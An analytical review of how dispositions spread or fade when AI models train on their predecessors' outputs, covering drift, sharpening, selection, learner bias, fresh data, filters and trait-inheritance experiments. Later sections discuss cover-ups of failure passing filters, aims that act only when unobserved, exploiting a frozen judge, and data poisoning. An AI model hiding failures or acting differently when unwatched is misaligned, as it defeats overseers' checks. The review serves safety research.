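Ferbach and colleagues keep the scores fixed, but people's tastes may shift with what they see, and an AI rater may change when developers retrain it along with the model it rates. In Wei, Xie and colleagues' *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026), preferences move slightly towards the average features of the model's latest outputs after each round.

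With fixed scores and unlimited samples, a lineage narrows to the best-scored disposition as long as that disposition is present at the start. If preferences can change, the lineage can narrow to any pattern, and a pattern with a large enough lead in both the outputs and the preferences becomes permanent.

A simplified version of their model shows how this could change the running example. The scores start at 0, 0.5 and 1 as before, and after each generation every score moves part of the way towards its disposition's current share. If it moves a tenth of the way, C still takes over. If it moves halfway, A has the highest score after two generations and C's share never exceeds 3%. A then takes over, because a rater who adapts quickly comes to like whatever is already common before a rare favourite can spread.

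Wei and colleagues ran their loop for 20 rounds on CIFAR-10. When the initial preference was for airplanes, their share rose from about 10% to more than 95%. When it was for cats, cats came to dominate instead. The starting preference decided which class dominated, but fixed preferences would have produced the same two results. In the main runs, the preferences moved only 1% of the way each round towards the class they already favoured.

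In two further runs, real images made up 90% of each training batch, and the class shares stayed close to equal whichever class the preference favoured at the start. The researchers proved that, with enough real data, a lineage always ends in the same state regardless of where it starts. But the proof relies on worst-case bounds, so at the strength of preference in these experiments, it guarantees this only if fewer than about one in ten billion training images are synthetic.

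In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) examined how far an AI rater's taste follows its own writing in two families of 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr. They had a copy of each model from every stage of post-training write short stories and judge pairs of stories by the other family. To measure a story's predictability, they recorded how much probability a separate model gave to each word that actually followed.

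Post-training made the stories 7% to 9% less surprising per token in OLMo-2 and 24% to 25% less in Zephyr, but it barely changed which stories the models judged better. In the central estimates, no post-trained model became even one percentage point more likely to choose the more predictable story in a pair, though the data are consistent with a shift of up to about five points on the pairs that differed most.

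This is evidence against the fastest version of co-evolving preferences, at least for one pass of post-training in small models. But even a shift of a point or two per round could matter over many generations. The trained judges also became more sensitive to a story's length and to the order in which the two stories appeared. If a lineage used such judges, selection could push it towards longer answers regardless of quality.

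### Raters who favour typical text

Some preferences turn selection into a kind of sharpening. Suppose a rater likes text better the more probable it is, so that r(x) = γ log pₜ(x) for some positive number γ. The curation update then becomes

pₜ₊₁(x) ∝ pₜ(x)¹⁺ᵞ

With γ = 0.25, this is the same as sampling at temperature 0.8. A lineage could therefore sharpen at every generation even if its developers always sampled at temperature 1.

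Human raters seem to have such a preference. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) describes research from 2025 in which annotators tended to favour answers that a base model found likelier, even among answers matched for correctness. Researchers call this typicality bias. Collecting more ratings doesn't remove it, because a scoring model that perfectly reproduced the raters' preferences would reproduce this one too.

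Researchers disagree about which stage of post-training narrows a model's output. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a study that attributed the narrowing to preference training. In that study, supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, preserved diversity. After preference training, repeated answers all meant the same thing for 40% to 79% of the questions in one test. But Nik Khah and Bahreini found that stories became more predictable to an outside model almost entirely during supervised fine-tuning, and they cite other work that identifies this stage as a major source of lost diversity. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* found that supervised fine-tuning could raise or lower a model's diversity towards that of its training data. These studies use different models and measures of diversity, so their results conflict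 less directly than their summaries suggest.

Reinforcement learning, which makes a model's rewarded attempts at tasks more likely, can also narrow a model. Researchers track this through entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many tokens and low when it nearly always picks the same one. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) attributes most of the drop in entropy to updates that raise the probability of tokens from better-than-average attempts. The diversity of the training problems also affected how entropy changed. *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026) calls the loss of entropy a critical challenge for this kind of training, partly because it leaves less variation for further training to work on.

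Rewards are only part of the cause. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, studied clipping, a rule that limits how much one update can change a token's probability. Limits on boosting tokens from good attempts lowered entropy, while limits on suppressing tokens from bad attempts raised it. The usual limit is relative to a token's current probability, so a 20% limit lets a token at 50% gain 10 percentage points but a token at 1% gain only 0.2. A clipping limit chosen without dispositions in mind could therefore hold C back even if C scored best.

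Developers can also counteract the loss. *STARE* (2026) describes a method that reweights the tokens that most influence entropy and steers entropy towards a target. The method kept training stable for thousands of steps in models with 1.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, and it beat competing methods by 4% to 8% on a mathematics test. Narrowing under reinforcement learning is therefore common but not inevitable. However, stable entropy doesn't guarantee that any particular rare disposition survives.

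### Learner bias

Even with no score and no sharpening, a learner may not copy its data exactly. In *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, Griffiths and Kalish (2007) studied how such imperfect copying changes human languages as each generation learns from the last. Their mathematics applies to any chain of learners that meets its assumptions.

Their learners are Bayesian. Each begins with a prior, P(h), which gives a probability to every hypothesis h before seeing any data. After seeing data d, it calculates a posterior, P(h|d), proportional to P(d|h)P(h). It then samples one hypothesis from the posterior and uses it to produce data for the next learner.

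Griffiths and Kalish proved that the probability of finding a learner with hypothesis h converges to the prior probability of h. The starting point doesn't matter, nor does the amount of data that passes between generations. The key step is short. If one generation's hypotheses follow the prior, then its data follow P(d), the distribution that the prior implies. The probability that the next learner picks h is

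Σ P(h|d) P(d) = P(h)

summed over all possible data, so the prior reproduces itself. Any other distribution moves towards it, because the prior influences every generation while the original data entered only once.

The theorem requires that the chain can eventually get from any hypothesis to any other. Neutral drift breaks this condition, because a perfect copier that has seen only A will only ever produce A. A learner whose prior allows for B and C can bring them back, so its lineage never settles permanently on one disposition. Instead, the proportion of time the lineage spends in each disposition stabilizes, as does the proportion of parallel lineages with each disposition.

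In the running example, suppose the learner's prior favours 30% A, 60% B and 10% C, and carries as much weight as ten observed outputs. Each generation trains on 100 outputs. On average, nine outputs in the first batch express B and the prior adds the equivalent of six more, so the next model's expected share of B is (9 + 6)/110, or 13.6%. Averaged across lineages, the shares are 53% A, 40% B and 7% C after ten generations, and they eventually reach the proportions of the prior.

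The batch size changes how long this process takes, but not where it ends. With 100 outputs, each generation closes about a tenth of the remaining gap. With 100,000 outputs and the same prior, each closes about a ten-thousandth, so ten generations would barely move the lineage. The theorem therefore doesn't show whether a real lineage would get near its prior before its developers stopped or changed the method.

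| Force | A, B and C after 5 generations | After 10 generations | Eventual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral drift (average over many lineages) | 90%, 9%, 1% | 90%, 9%, 1% | One disposition, chosen by chance |
| Sharpening at temperature 0.8 | 99.9%, 0.1%, almost 0 | Almost 100%, 0, 0 | A |
| Selection with scores 0, 0.5 and 1 | 25.9%, 31.5%, 42.6% | 0.4%, 5.7%, 93.9% | C |
| Learner bias (average over many lineages) | 67%, 28%, 4% | 53%, 40%, 7% | 30%, 60%, 10% |
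| Sharpening and selection together | 94.5%, 5.1%, 0.4% | 99.2%, 0.8%, almost 0 | A |

Sharpening and selection together can produce a tipping point, near which a small difference in the first model changes which pattern the lineage narrows to. If a developer samples at temperature 0.8 and then applies the scores, C declines although it scores best, because sharpening shrinks it faster than selection can enlarge it. If C had started at 2% instead of 1%, with the extra percentage point taken from A, selection would have outweighed sharpening, and C would have overtaken A by generation 14.

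### Learners that choose the most probable hypothesis

The result changes if each learner picks the hypothesis with the highest posterior probability instead of sampling. Griffiths and Kalish worked through a case with two languages, where the prior gives the first a probability of 60%. Half of the situations a learner might observe don't distinguish the languages, and speakers make errors 5% of the time. Learners that sample end up with the first language 60% of the time, compared with about 95% for learners that maximise.

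The difference comes from the uninformative half of the data, where a sampler picks the first language 60% of the time but a maximiser picks it every time. The size of the maximiser's preference hardly matters, because any prior between 50% and 95% in favour of the first language gives the same 95% in the end.

In *Innateness and Culture in the Evolution of Language*, Dowman, Kirby and Griffiths found an even larger effect in a model where languages could be more or less regular. The prior gave fully regular languages a combined probability of 2.3%, but they made up 58% of the long-run distribution when maximising learners saw ten examples per generation, and 84% when the learners saw three. A regular rule can survive if a learner sees one instance of it, but an exception is lost unless the learner sees that particular exception.

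In a self-trained lineage, a slight tendency in the base model could become a near-universal disposition. Testing the base model once might not reveal the danger, because the tendency could be too small to stand out.

It isn't clear which of the two learners a language model resembles. Griffiths and Kalish note that one can interpret gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks, as a search for the most probable hypothesis, which suggests that a language model would exaggerate the prior's biases. But a trained language model gives probabilities to many outputs rather than choosing one, which is closer to sampling. The theorem also assumes that every learner has the same prior. This holds for restarted training but not for continued training, where each generation starts with the biases the last one acquired.

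### A test with language models

*Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) tested these ideas on two 7-billion-parameter models, LLaMA-2 and Mistral. In each of ten generations, the current model wrote 50,000 passages, and the researchers fine-tuned a fresh copy of the base model on them. They ran every condition with five random seeds.

The language became more regular, as the theory predicts for learners that favour simple patterns. Irregular English verb forms declined by 43%. By the third generation the models had replaced "wrung" with "wringed", while very common forms such as "went" mostly survived to the tenth. The rarest quarter of sentence constructions kept 32% of its original diversity, compared with 88% for the most common quarter. Constructions that depend on context, such as rhetorical questions, lasted 4.2 generations on average, while basic grammatical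 patterns lasted 8.7.

In their main test, Guo and colleagues measured compositionality by how consistently sentences with similar meanings had similar grammatical forms. In LLaMA-2 the score rose from 0.41 to 0.47 over three generations, then fell to 0.31 by the tenth. The researchers had predicted this rise and fall from experiments on human language learning, where pressure for a language to be easy to learn first produced structure and then, without a matching pressure to communicate, stripped away useful distinctions.

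The early rise could also have come from the models tidying up inconsistent human text. To check this, the researchers ran a second chain that started from artificial text with perfectly regular grammar. Its score rose from 0.52 to 0.54, then fell to 0.33. This rise was much smaller, so tidying up may explain part of the original rise, but probably not all of it.

The more important finding about where lineages end is that the two chains finished close together, at 0.31 and 0.33, despite starting 0.11 apart. Convergence to a shared prior would produce this pattern. However, the natural-text chain's score was still falling late in the run, from 0.38 in generation 7 to 0.31 in generation 10, so the two scores may have come close without settling at a shared value. A more direct test would measure the base model's own tendencies and check whether long chains approach them.

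Sharpening also makes this result harder to interpret. Guo and colleagues generated text at temperature 0.8 with a nucleus threshold of 0.95, the settings that eliminated B and C within two generations in the simple example above. The rise and fall persisted at temperature 1, with the peak one generation later, so temperature alone didn't cause it, but the experiment still doesn't isolate the effect of learner bias.

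The convergence theorem doesn't predict the rise and fall by itself either. Guo and colleagues call the link between their models and Bayesian learners a structural correspondence, and acknowledge that nobody knows when fine-tuning approximates Bayesian sampling. The experiment is good evidence that the learner and the filter shape what survives self-training, but weaker evidence that a language-model lineage converges to its prior in the theorem's exact sense.

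The evidence on filtering is stronger. When the researchers kept a random 70% of the passages in each generation, compositionality fell to 0.33, much as it did with no filter. When they kept the 70% that a larger model scored highest for question answering, internal consistency and summarisation, it stayed at 0.48. The result held with an evaluator from a different model family. Selecting passages by score, rather than simply discarding data, therefore prevented the decline seen in the unfiltered chain.

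### Typical text and text that meets a norm

Riis reached a similar conclusion mathematically, using word-prediction models that can also look several words ahead. He compared two rules for what enters the shared text that later models learn from.

Under the descriptive rule, the models publish whatever they would typically write. Over the generations, the text loses any structure that spans more words than a model can see at once, and looking ahead then brings no benefit. Under the normative rule, what they publish depends on a standard such as correctness, quality or novelty. If meeting that standard requires long-range structure, some of that structure persists.

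Both rules can lead to a stable body of text, so stability alone is weak evidence of how much a lineage has lost. Some dispositions also span a long stretch of text. Keeping a promise, for example, involves making it and acting on it much later. If Riis's result carries over, a lineage that trained on its own typical output could keep making promises but stop honouring them. However, his theorem covers only simple word-prediction models, and he doesn't claim that it holds for modern language models.

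A norm can also remove things that developers want to keep. Riis points out that publishing only finished work leaves out the failed attempts and intermediate steps that could teach later learners how to search for solutions. If A, B and C are responses to a failed task, a filter that kept only successes would delete every honest admission of failure, but it could keep any cover-up that passed as a success. It would then favour C, even though it has no rule about honesty.

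### Telling the forces apart

Researchers can learn which force is at work by running the same chain many times from one starting model and comparing the results. Under neutral drift, different runs narrow to different patterns, and the chance that a run narrows to a given pattern is proportional to that pattern's starting share. If a force with a consistent direction dominates, most runs narrow to the same pattern.

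When runs all end with a disposition that was already common, their agreement is weak evidence of anything beyond drift. If A starts at 90%, all ten runs will end with A about 35% of the time through drift alone, and it would take 29 runs to bring that probability below 5%. A more even start gives a stronger test. If A starts at 50% and B and C at 25% each, all ten runs would end with A by chance only about once in a thousand tries.

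Changing the start then helps separate the directional forces. If B has the 50% share instead and the winner changes from A to B, the lineage is amplifying whatever is common, which points to sharpening. Selection with a fixed score or learner bias would favour the same disposition from both starts. Replacing the scorer with a random filter, as Guo and colleagues did, shows whether the result depends on selection, and replacing the base model shows whether it depends on the learner. When two forces produce a tipping point, runs from one start may all reach the same result while runs from a slightly different start all reach another, so researchers would need to try several starts.

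Running a full chain takes a lot of compute, but the first generation already provides some of the information. With batches of 100, drift leaves C at 1% after one generation, averaged over many runs. In the examples above, sharpening lowers it to 0.3%, while selection raises it to 2.5% and learner bias to 1.8%. These early shifts can reveal a direction, but they can't always predict where the lineage ends up, since errors can change over successive rounds, as they did in the diffusion model.

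Researchers also have to decide what counts as agreement between lineages. In *Culture and biology in the origins of linguistic structure* (2017), Kirby describes an experiment in which people copied a drawing, and each copy became the model for the next person. Separate chains that began with the same drawing ended with different ones. But the drawings consistently became simpler when people drew from memory, and did not when people could see the drawing they were copying. Comparing the final drawings with each other would have suggested that the outcome was due to chance, but measuring their complexity revealed a shared bias. AI lineages might likewise differ in their particular habits but all move towards, say, simpler or more agreeable ones.

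## What outside data and outside tests preserve

In most of the calculations so far, a lineage was trained on outside data only at the start. Developers can instead add outside data to every training set, which can bring back patterns that the lineage has lost. They can also test outputs against something the lineage doesn't control, such as whether a program runs, and discard those that fail. Both methods can prevent some forms of collapse, but it is less clear whether they protect a lineage's aims.

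### Replacing, accumulating and mixing data

Much of the early evidence that developers can avoid collapse came from *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* in 2024. Besides analysing linear regression, Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained chains of small language models on simple children's stories. Error on the original kind of story rose over the generations when each model's stories replaced the previous training set, but stayed level or fell when they were added to it. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, so the original data doesn't have to come from humans to prevent collapse.

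Accumulation also gives later models more data, which might have explained the difference. To check this, the researchers enlarged the all-synthetic training sets to the same size. Error still rose, though more slowly. *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (2026) reports a similar result for medical data. Adding more synthetic records did not prevent degradation, but mixing in real records preserved the original distribution, and adding more of them preserved it better.

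Rare features can disappear even when the average error stays stable. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained image models on an accumulating set of faces, the generated faces still varied in major features such as gender but no longer seemed to include glasses or accessories.

Training on all the accumulated data also takes more and more compute. *Collapse or Thrive* (Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) tested a compromise in which each model trains on a fixed-size sample of that data. Performance declined slowly under this compromise, collapsed when new data replaced the old, and remained stable when models trained on everything.

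Bakshi and Chakraborty (2026), in *From Collapse to Improvement*, compared these options within one mathematical model. Their learner copies the shares in its training data, as in neutral drift, but a proportion α of each batch is fresh data from the original source. Let R be the expected squared error, which sums the squared differences between the model's shares and the true ones. With nₜ samples in generation t,

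Rₜ = H*/nₜ + (1 − 1/nₜ)(1 − α)²Rₜ₋₁

where H* is the diversity of the original source. H*/nₜ is the new sampling error, and the rest is what remains of the error inherited from the previous model.

Suppose every generation has 100 samples. Without fresh data, the error eventually reaches 100 times that of the first model. One fresh sample in each batch reduces this to about 34 times, and ten reduce it to about five. Accumulating the data from every generation, without adding anything fresh, limits the error to at most 2.6 times the first model's. But if the batches grow without limit and a fixed proportion of each is fresh, the error falls to zero, which accumulation alone can't achieve.

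Bakshi and Chakraborty also proved, for a broad class of error measures, that reused data can't replace fresh data. If the second round of data depends on the world only through the first, then for any method that uses both rounds, some method that uses only the first does at least as well. The theorem doesn't account for how much computation a method needs, so it doesn't rule out useful self-training. A model might spend a long time solving a problem and then train its successor to solve it quickly, even though the solution was already implicit in the first model.

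A small GPT-2 model was also trained on film plots. Its error rose sharply when every round after the first used only generated plots, and changed little when generated plots accumulated alongside the real ones. At least one of the two chains that received new real plots in every round improved.

### Strong model collapse

In *Strong Model Collapse*, Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024) seemed to reach the opposite conclusion. They found that even if only 1% of the training data is synthetic, adding more data can eventually stop improving the model, which is collapse in the scaling sense.

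Their main results concern linear regression on a mixture of real and synthetic data. When data are plentiful, the synthetic part adds an error of roughly

p² × (mismatch between synthetic and real data)

where p is the synthetic share. A larger training set doesn't remove this error if p stays the same. However, the error can be very small: at a share of 1%, it is only a ten-thousandth of the mismatch. The researchers also found that larger models could suffer more, up to the size at which a model can fit its training data exactly. Tests with small GPT-2 models supported the theory.

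Bakshi and Chakraborty's formula contains the same limit. With unlimited samples in one generation, the remaining error is (1 − α)²Rₜ₋₁, where 1 − α is the synthetic share of the data and Rₜ₋₁ is the previous model's error. Dohmatob and colleagues assume a synthetic source that never improves, so this error remains. In a chain, each improved model generates the next batch of synthetic data, so the error shrinks every generation. If half the data are synthetic, the error falls to a quarter of its initial value after one generation and a sixteenth after two.

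The two results are therefore compatible, and which one applies depends on whether the source of synthetic data improves. The optimistic result also assumes a learner that copies without bias. A network that sharpened its data in every generation would keep adding new error, which fresh data could limit but not eliminate.

*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), a large study of single-round training, suggests that the kind of synthetic text matters too. It found that mixing natural text with machine-rephrased text did not degrade models at foreseeable scales. Textbook-style text that a model had written from scratch often degraded them, even when mixed with a large proportion of natural text. This may be because a rephrased document keeps much of the original's content, which comes from outside the loop.

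### How many outside samples a lineage needs

Error rates don't show whether a particular disposition survives. Gilestro addressed this by treating outside data like immigration into an isolated population. The question is how diverse a lineage is in the long run if each successor trains on n outputs of its predecessor and m samples from a fixed outside source, where m is much smaller than n.

Tracing two outputs of a late model back through the training examples they copy shows how much diversity remains. In each generation, the two lines of descent have about a 1/n chance of meeting in the same example, in which case the outputs are identical. Each line also has about an m/n chance of reaching an outside sample, so the chance that one of them does is about 2m/n. The other line will eventually reach an outside sample too, so the two outputs are independent draws from the source and differ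 with probability H*, the source's own diversity.

Reaching the outside is 2m times as likely as meeting, so it happens first with probability 2m/(2m + 1). The lineage's diversity therefore settles at about

H = H* × 2m/(2m + 1)

One outside sample per generation keeps two thirds of the source's diversity, and ten keep 95%. The size of the inherited set doesn't affect these figures, because a larger set slows drift but dilutes the outside samples to the same degree. Bakshi and Chakraborty's formula gives the same result when the fresh share is small. Its long-run error is H*/(2m + 1), where H* is the source's diversity and m is the number of outside samples per generation, and this equals the missing diversity.

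The rule is much less reassuring for rare dispositions. If a disposition makes up a share p of the outside source, the chance that m samples include it at least once is 1 − (1 − p)ᵐ. When m = 1/p, that chance is only about 63%.

| Outside samples per generation (m) | Diversity kept | Chance of including a 1% disposition | Chance of including a 0.01% disposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 1% | 0.01% |
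| 10 | 95% | 10% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 99.5% | 63% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 99.95% | practically 100% | 10% |
| 10,000 | practically 100% | practically 100% | 63% |

In the running example, ten outside samples per generation keep 95% of the diversity, but nine times out of ten they contain no C. If a lineage has lost C, it takes about ten generations on average for C to reappear. Even then, a single example in a large batch has a 37% chance of leaving no copies in the next batch. Each generation would need about 300 outside samples to have a 95% chance of including C among them.

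Choosing outside samples carefully can reduce the number needed. Gilestro simulated 1,000 items in ten topics. Spending all the outside samples on one topic preserved about half of that topic's rare items, while spreading them over all ten preserved 7%. A developer who wants to preserve honest admissions of failure would therefore do better to collect examples of failed tasks than to add more general text. As with generated text, samples that aren't independent of one another help less.

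Outside data can also introduce an unwanted disposition, and the count matters here too. Gilestro cites research on data poisoning in which about 250 planted documents were enough to teach a rare behaviour to models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, even though the larger models were trained on 20 times as much data.

The number of outside samples may also help explain the slow decline Kazdan and colleagues observed. If each model trains on 1,000 items drawn from an accumulating pool, and every batch in the pool is the same size, about 100 of those items are original after ten generations but only ten after a hundred. Under full accumulation, where each model trains on the whole pool, the share of original data falls in the same way, but the number of original items stays constant.

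### Filters and self-review

Outside tests have a less consistent record, partly because many filters rely on the model's own judgment. In *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training* (2026), Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues started with OLMo-2 models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. In each of three rounds, each model generated a billion tokens and then continued its pretraining on them. Some models started from an empty prompt, while others continued 3 or 64 tokens of real text.

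After three rounds, the average score on six benchmarks fell under every prompt condition. The smaller model's score dropped from 59.9 to between 58.4 and 59.0, and the larger one's from 65.3 to between 63.1 and 63.6. Training instead on a billion tokens from one of OLMo-2's own training corpora raised the smaller model's score to 60.6 and left the larger one's at 65.3, so the extra training alone doesn't explain the losses.

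The researchers also tried filtering the smaller model's text by how predictable it was to that same model, which brought in no outside information. After one round, the scores were between 59.5 and 59.9, no better than at the start. In Guo and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, filtering by a larger model's scores prevented a decline in compositionality.

Loss of variety may not have caused the decline in OLMo-2. Nakamura and colleagues measured how similar the generated texts were to one another and found no consistent relationship with benchmark scores. Outside samples chosen only to restore diversity might therefore not have restored performance.

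*When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (Song, Cai and Zhao, 2026) compared self-review with simple outside checks. The researchers put four code models, with 1.1 billion to 7 billion parameters, through five rounds of writing programs and fine-tuning on 5,000 of them. One outside filter kept programs that compiled, and another removed short or repetitive ones. In self-review, the model kept either the quarter of its programs that were most predictable to it or the quarter it rated most "good" rather than "bad". The researchers also ran the loop without a filter.

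Every model finished below its starting score on both main programming tests. Qwen2.5-Coder, for example, initially solved 37.2% of the problems in HumanEval+. After five rounds, it solved 4.3% without a filter, 9.8% with the compilation filter and 12.2% when it rated its own programs. Self-rating gave the best final HumanEval+ score for three of the four models. On the other test, StarCoder2 did better with no filter than with any of the four filters.

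Song and colleagues conclude that stable training requires outside verification. Their results are weaker evidence for this than they suggest, because none of the outside filters checked whether a program gave the right answer. In the fifth round, about 90% of the programs that passed Qwen's compilation filter ran, compared with 33% of those it wrote without a filter. The filter roughly preserved what it tested, whether code could run, but the model became worse at solving problems.

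Fresh data didn't help in this experiment either. With 5% fresh, verified data added to programs that had passed a filter, the model kept only 18% of its starting score, compared with 25% with the filter alone and 36% with neither. Adding 250 fresh samples per round should offset nearly all the diversity lost to random sampling, so something else must have caused most of the decline. One possible cause is the fine-tuning itself. Without a filter, about four fifths of the smallest model's total drop on HumanEval+ came in the first round, which is far too fast for drift to explain.

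Self-review also has a weakness that may appear only later. Song and colleagues proved that if a model gives the same score to everything it is likely to write, reviewing its own work has no effect. They also report a case in which a model's ratings of its programs rose while the programs became less correct, so someone monitoring only the ratings would have thought the lineage was improving.

A test from outside the lineage can still be too narrow. Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, considered institutions such as hospitals that can check synthetic records only against their own patients' records. They proved that if a lineage keeps selecting the outputs closest to such a reference, its average moves to the reference and its variance shrinks to zero. This happens even if the lineage accumulates all its data, which would otherwise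 keep the variance above zero. Checking every answer against a short list of approved ones could narrow a lineage's dispositions in the same way.

### Anchors available to an AI-run population

If AI systems ran their own training, they would still have several anchors. The largest is stored human text, which they could sample again in every generation. Sampling this archive can preserve the dispositions it contains but can't fill its gaps. People have written a great deal about honesty and promises but much less about how an AI should behave when it chooses its successor's training data, so preserving a good disposition in that situation could require a very large or carefully selected sample. Sampling would also preserve the archive's many stories about machines that betray their makers.

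A population of AI systems could cheaply test programs millions of times a day, and could check mathematical arguments just as often with proof checkers, which verify each step. But a program can pass its tests and still do the wrong thing, and if the same systems write both the program and the tests, they may make the same mistake in both. Physical experiments are slower and more expensive. Their results don't depend on what the population predicts, although the population would still choose which experiments to run and how to interpret the results.

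Some models would not need direct access to an anchor. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) analyses networks of models that learn from one another. A model that trains only on synthetic data can avoid collapse if all its sources are stable, for instance because they never change or because they learn only from other stable sources. A frozen early model could therefore serve as an anchor for later ones, but it would also pass on its errors.

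A written statement of principles, such as Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude, can stabilize a lineage's aims more directly, since random sampling can't change its text. But if the newest model writes the examples and judges whether they comply, the interpretation of that text can still change.

Song and colleagues' mathematics suggests that a small misreading of a principle could have a large effect where acceptable behaviour is already rare. Suppose a reviewer's chance of accepting an output never differs from that of a fixed standard by more than ε, and the standard accepts at least a share z of the outputs. Then at most a share ε/z of the probability in the accepted distribution can be in the wrong place. With an error of one percentage point, that limit is 2% if the standard accepts half of the outputs, but 50% if it accepts only 2% of them.

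A developer could prevent the judge's interpretation from drifting by using the same frozen judge in every generation. But later models could then learn to exploit its mistakes, since selection would favour any output it overrated. Regular human review would help with both problems, provided the reviewers looked at enough cases and could recognise bad ones.

### Whether anchors protect skills more than aims

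Many of these outside data sources and tests seem better at preserving a system's skills than its aims. A bridge that can't bear its load will fall whatever its designer wanted, and a wrong calculation will give a wrong prediction. But a correct calculation can serve a bad goal, so testing the calculations of two equally competent systems can't show which one has acceptable aims.

If two aims pass a test at the same rate, their relative shares stay the same apart from random drift, as with outputs that a rater scores equally. The test can speed up this drift because the successor trains only on the outputs that pass. If a developer generates 10,000 outputs and keeps 1,000, aims drift ten times as fast as they would if the successor trained on all 10,000.

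Gilestro simulated what can happen when a population has no outside standard. Each of 60 agents had 12 traits, and the value of a trait depended on which others accompanied it, so there were many mediocre combinations that no single change could improve. Over 80 generations, the agents adapted according to a score of

g × (true performance) + (1 − g) × (agreement with the population)

With outside evaluation and mechanisms that maintained diversity and recombined traits, the population came close to the best possible combination of traits. When g was zero, only agreement counted, and the population settled confidently on a poor combination.

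As Gilestro notes, this version fails by construction, since a rule that rewards agreement will produce agreement. The simulation shows why the scoring rule matters, but it doesn't show that real AI systems would judge one another this way. A population could use a true-performance score for engineering, because bridges and programs can fail. It might have no comparable test for its aims unless people supplied a standard. Without one, its members might have only one another's approval to go by.

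This argument applies to outside tests more than to outside data. The formula for outside samples is the same for a skill and for a disposition such as admitting mistakes. Enough good examples in the outside data can keep a disposition in the lineage even if no test rewards it. People can also judge aims directly, for example by objecting to what an AI system does or refusing to use it. Aims are harder to anchor mainly because good examples are scarce in the situations that matter most, and because judging an aim usually takes more than checking an answer.

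Another reply is that many aims affect performance. A system that doesn't care whether its work is correct will probably make more mistakes, and one that hides its failures may leave errors for its successors to build on. Tests of skill would then select against both. This reply is stronger when batches are large, because drift is weaker and even slight differences in pass rates accumulate.

But selecting outputs with a test favours whatever passes it. Suppose covering up a failure raises an output's chance of passing from 60% to 66%. The odds of a cover-up then grow by 10% per generation. If cover-ups start at 1% of outputs, they reach about 2.6% after ten generations and a majority after just under 50. If a more thorough test cut the pass rate of cover-ups to 54%, they would decline at a similar pace.

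How well an outside test protects an aim depends on whether acting on that aim helps an output pass. Carelessness is relatively easy to select against because it causes errors in ordinary work. An aim that affects behaviour only when nobody is checking could survive any number of coding tests and experiments, as could the aim of pleasing the grader. To select against aims like these, developers would need to test the system in situations where it believes nobody is checking and the wrong aim would lead it to act differently.

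## What experiments show about inherited dispositions

Most of the experiments described so far tracked words, error rates or types of image. Some researchers have measured dispositions directly, by giving a model a tendency such as flattery and checking whether its successors keep it. These tendencies usually persisted or faded, and they grew reliably only when each generation started from its predecessor's weights and developers also trained it to prefer its predecessor's answers.

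### Seven traits passed on by imitation

Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest test in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*. (An operation is idempotent if repeating it has no further effect.) They gave the first model in each chain one of seven traits: sycophancy, hopelessness, misanthropy, a superstitious faith in luck, a mystical style they called "bliss", pessimism about Nvidia's shares, or "misalignment", which here meant giving reckless advice. Each model then generated training data for the next.

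To measure a trait, the researchers asked each model 12 open questions, such as when to give up or how to make friends. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, scored the answers from 1 to 100 for trait strength and for coherence. A trait counted as amplified if its score in the fourth generation or later was at least 15 points higher than in the first model with the trait. This threshold excludes most noise, but a trait that grew by one point per generation would take 15 generations to reach it.

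Two of the three training methods rely on imitation. In supervised fine-tuning, a fresh copy of a chat model learned from its predecessor's answers to people asking for advice. In synthetic document training, a fresh copy learned from free-form documents, as a small-scale stand-in for pretraining on web text.

Under both methods, traits mostly held steady or declined. With enough data, the bliss trait stayed at about the same level for 20 generations in a 4-billion-parameter model. If restarted chains converge to the learner's prior, one would expect roughly this, a decline towards the original model's behaviour.

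Only 12 of 270 document-training trials showed amplification: five for bliss, five for pessimism about Nvidia and two for misalignment. In the clearest cases, the trait grew when each generation trained on 30 documents, but held steady or declined with 50. Supervised fine-tuning was just as sensitive to the number of examples. The faith in luck grew in some chains when the researchers used 24 examples to instil it, but fell almost to zero by the sixth generation when they used 26.

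This looks partly like random drift. With only 30 documents per generation, a few chains will overrepresent a trait by luck. The researchers repeated several amplifying runs, each from its original first model but with new random seeds, and 43 of the 170 repeats amplified again. But 36 of those 43 involved hopelessness, which grew in more than half of its repeats, so something in those first models was probably pushing the trait upwards.

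When the researchers also retrained the first model, only one of 170 repeats amplified the trait. This figure makes amplification look rarer than it is, because many of the retrained models never acquired the trait, and a chain can't amplify a trait that its first model lacks. For hopelessness, going from 14 to 16 examples was enough to raise the first model from a 5% threshold to a 40% one.

### Continued preference training

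The third method was direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred answer in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one. Roe and colleagues took the preferred answers from the latest model and the rejected ones from the original model, to represent users who always like the newest version best. Each generation started from its predecessor's weights.

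Under these conditions, traits grew across a wide range of settings, sometimes to an extreme. Bliss and faith in luck grew strongly, misanthropy moderately, and misalignment very little. When each generation instead started from the original model, traits mostly stopped growing.

A simplified calculation shows why the starting weights matter. Measure a trait by its log odds, the logarithm of the chance that an answer shows it divided by the chance that it doesn't. Let g be the gap in log odds between the latest model and the original. The preferred and rejected answers differ because of this gap, so suppose that one round of training adds kg to the log odds of whichever model it starts from. The new gap is then

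continued training: (1 + k)g

restarted training: kg

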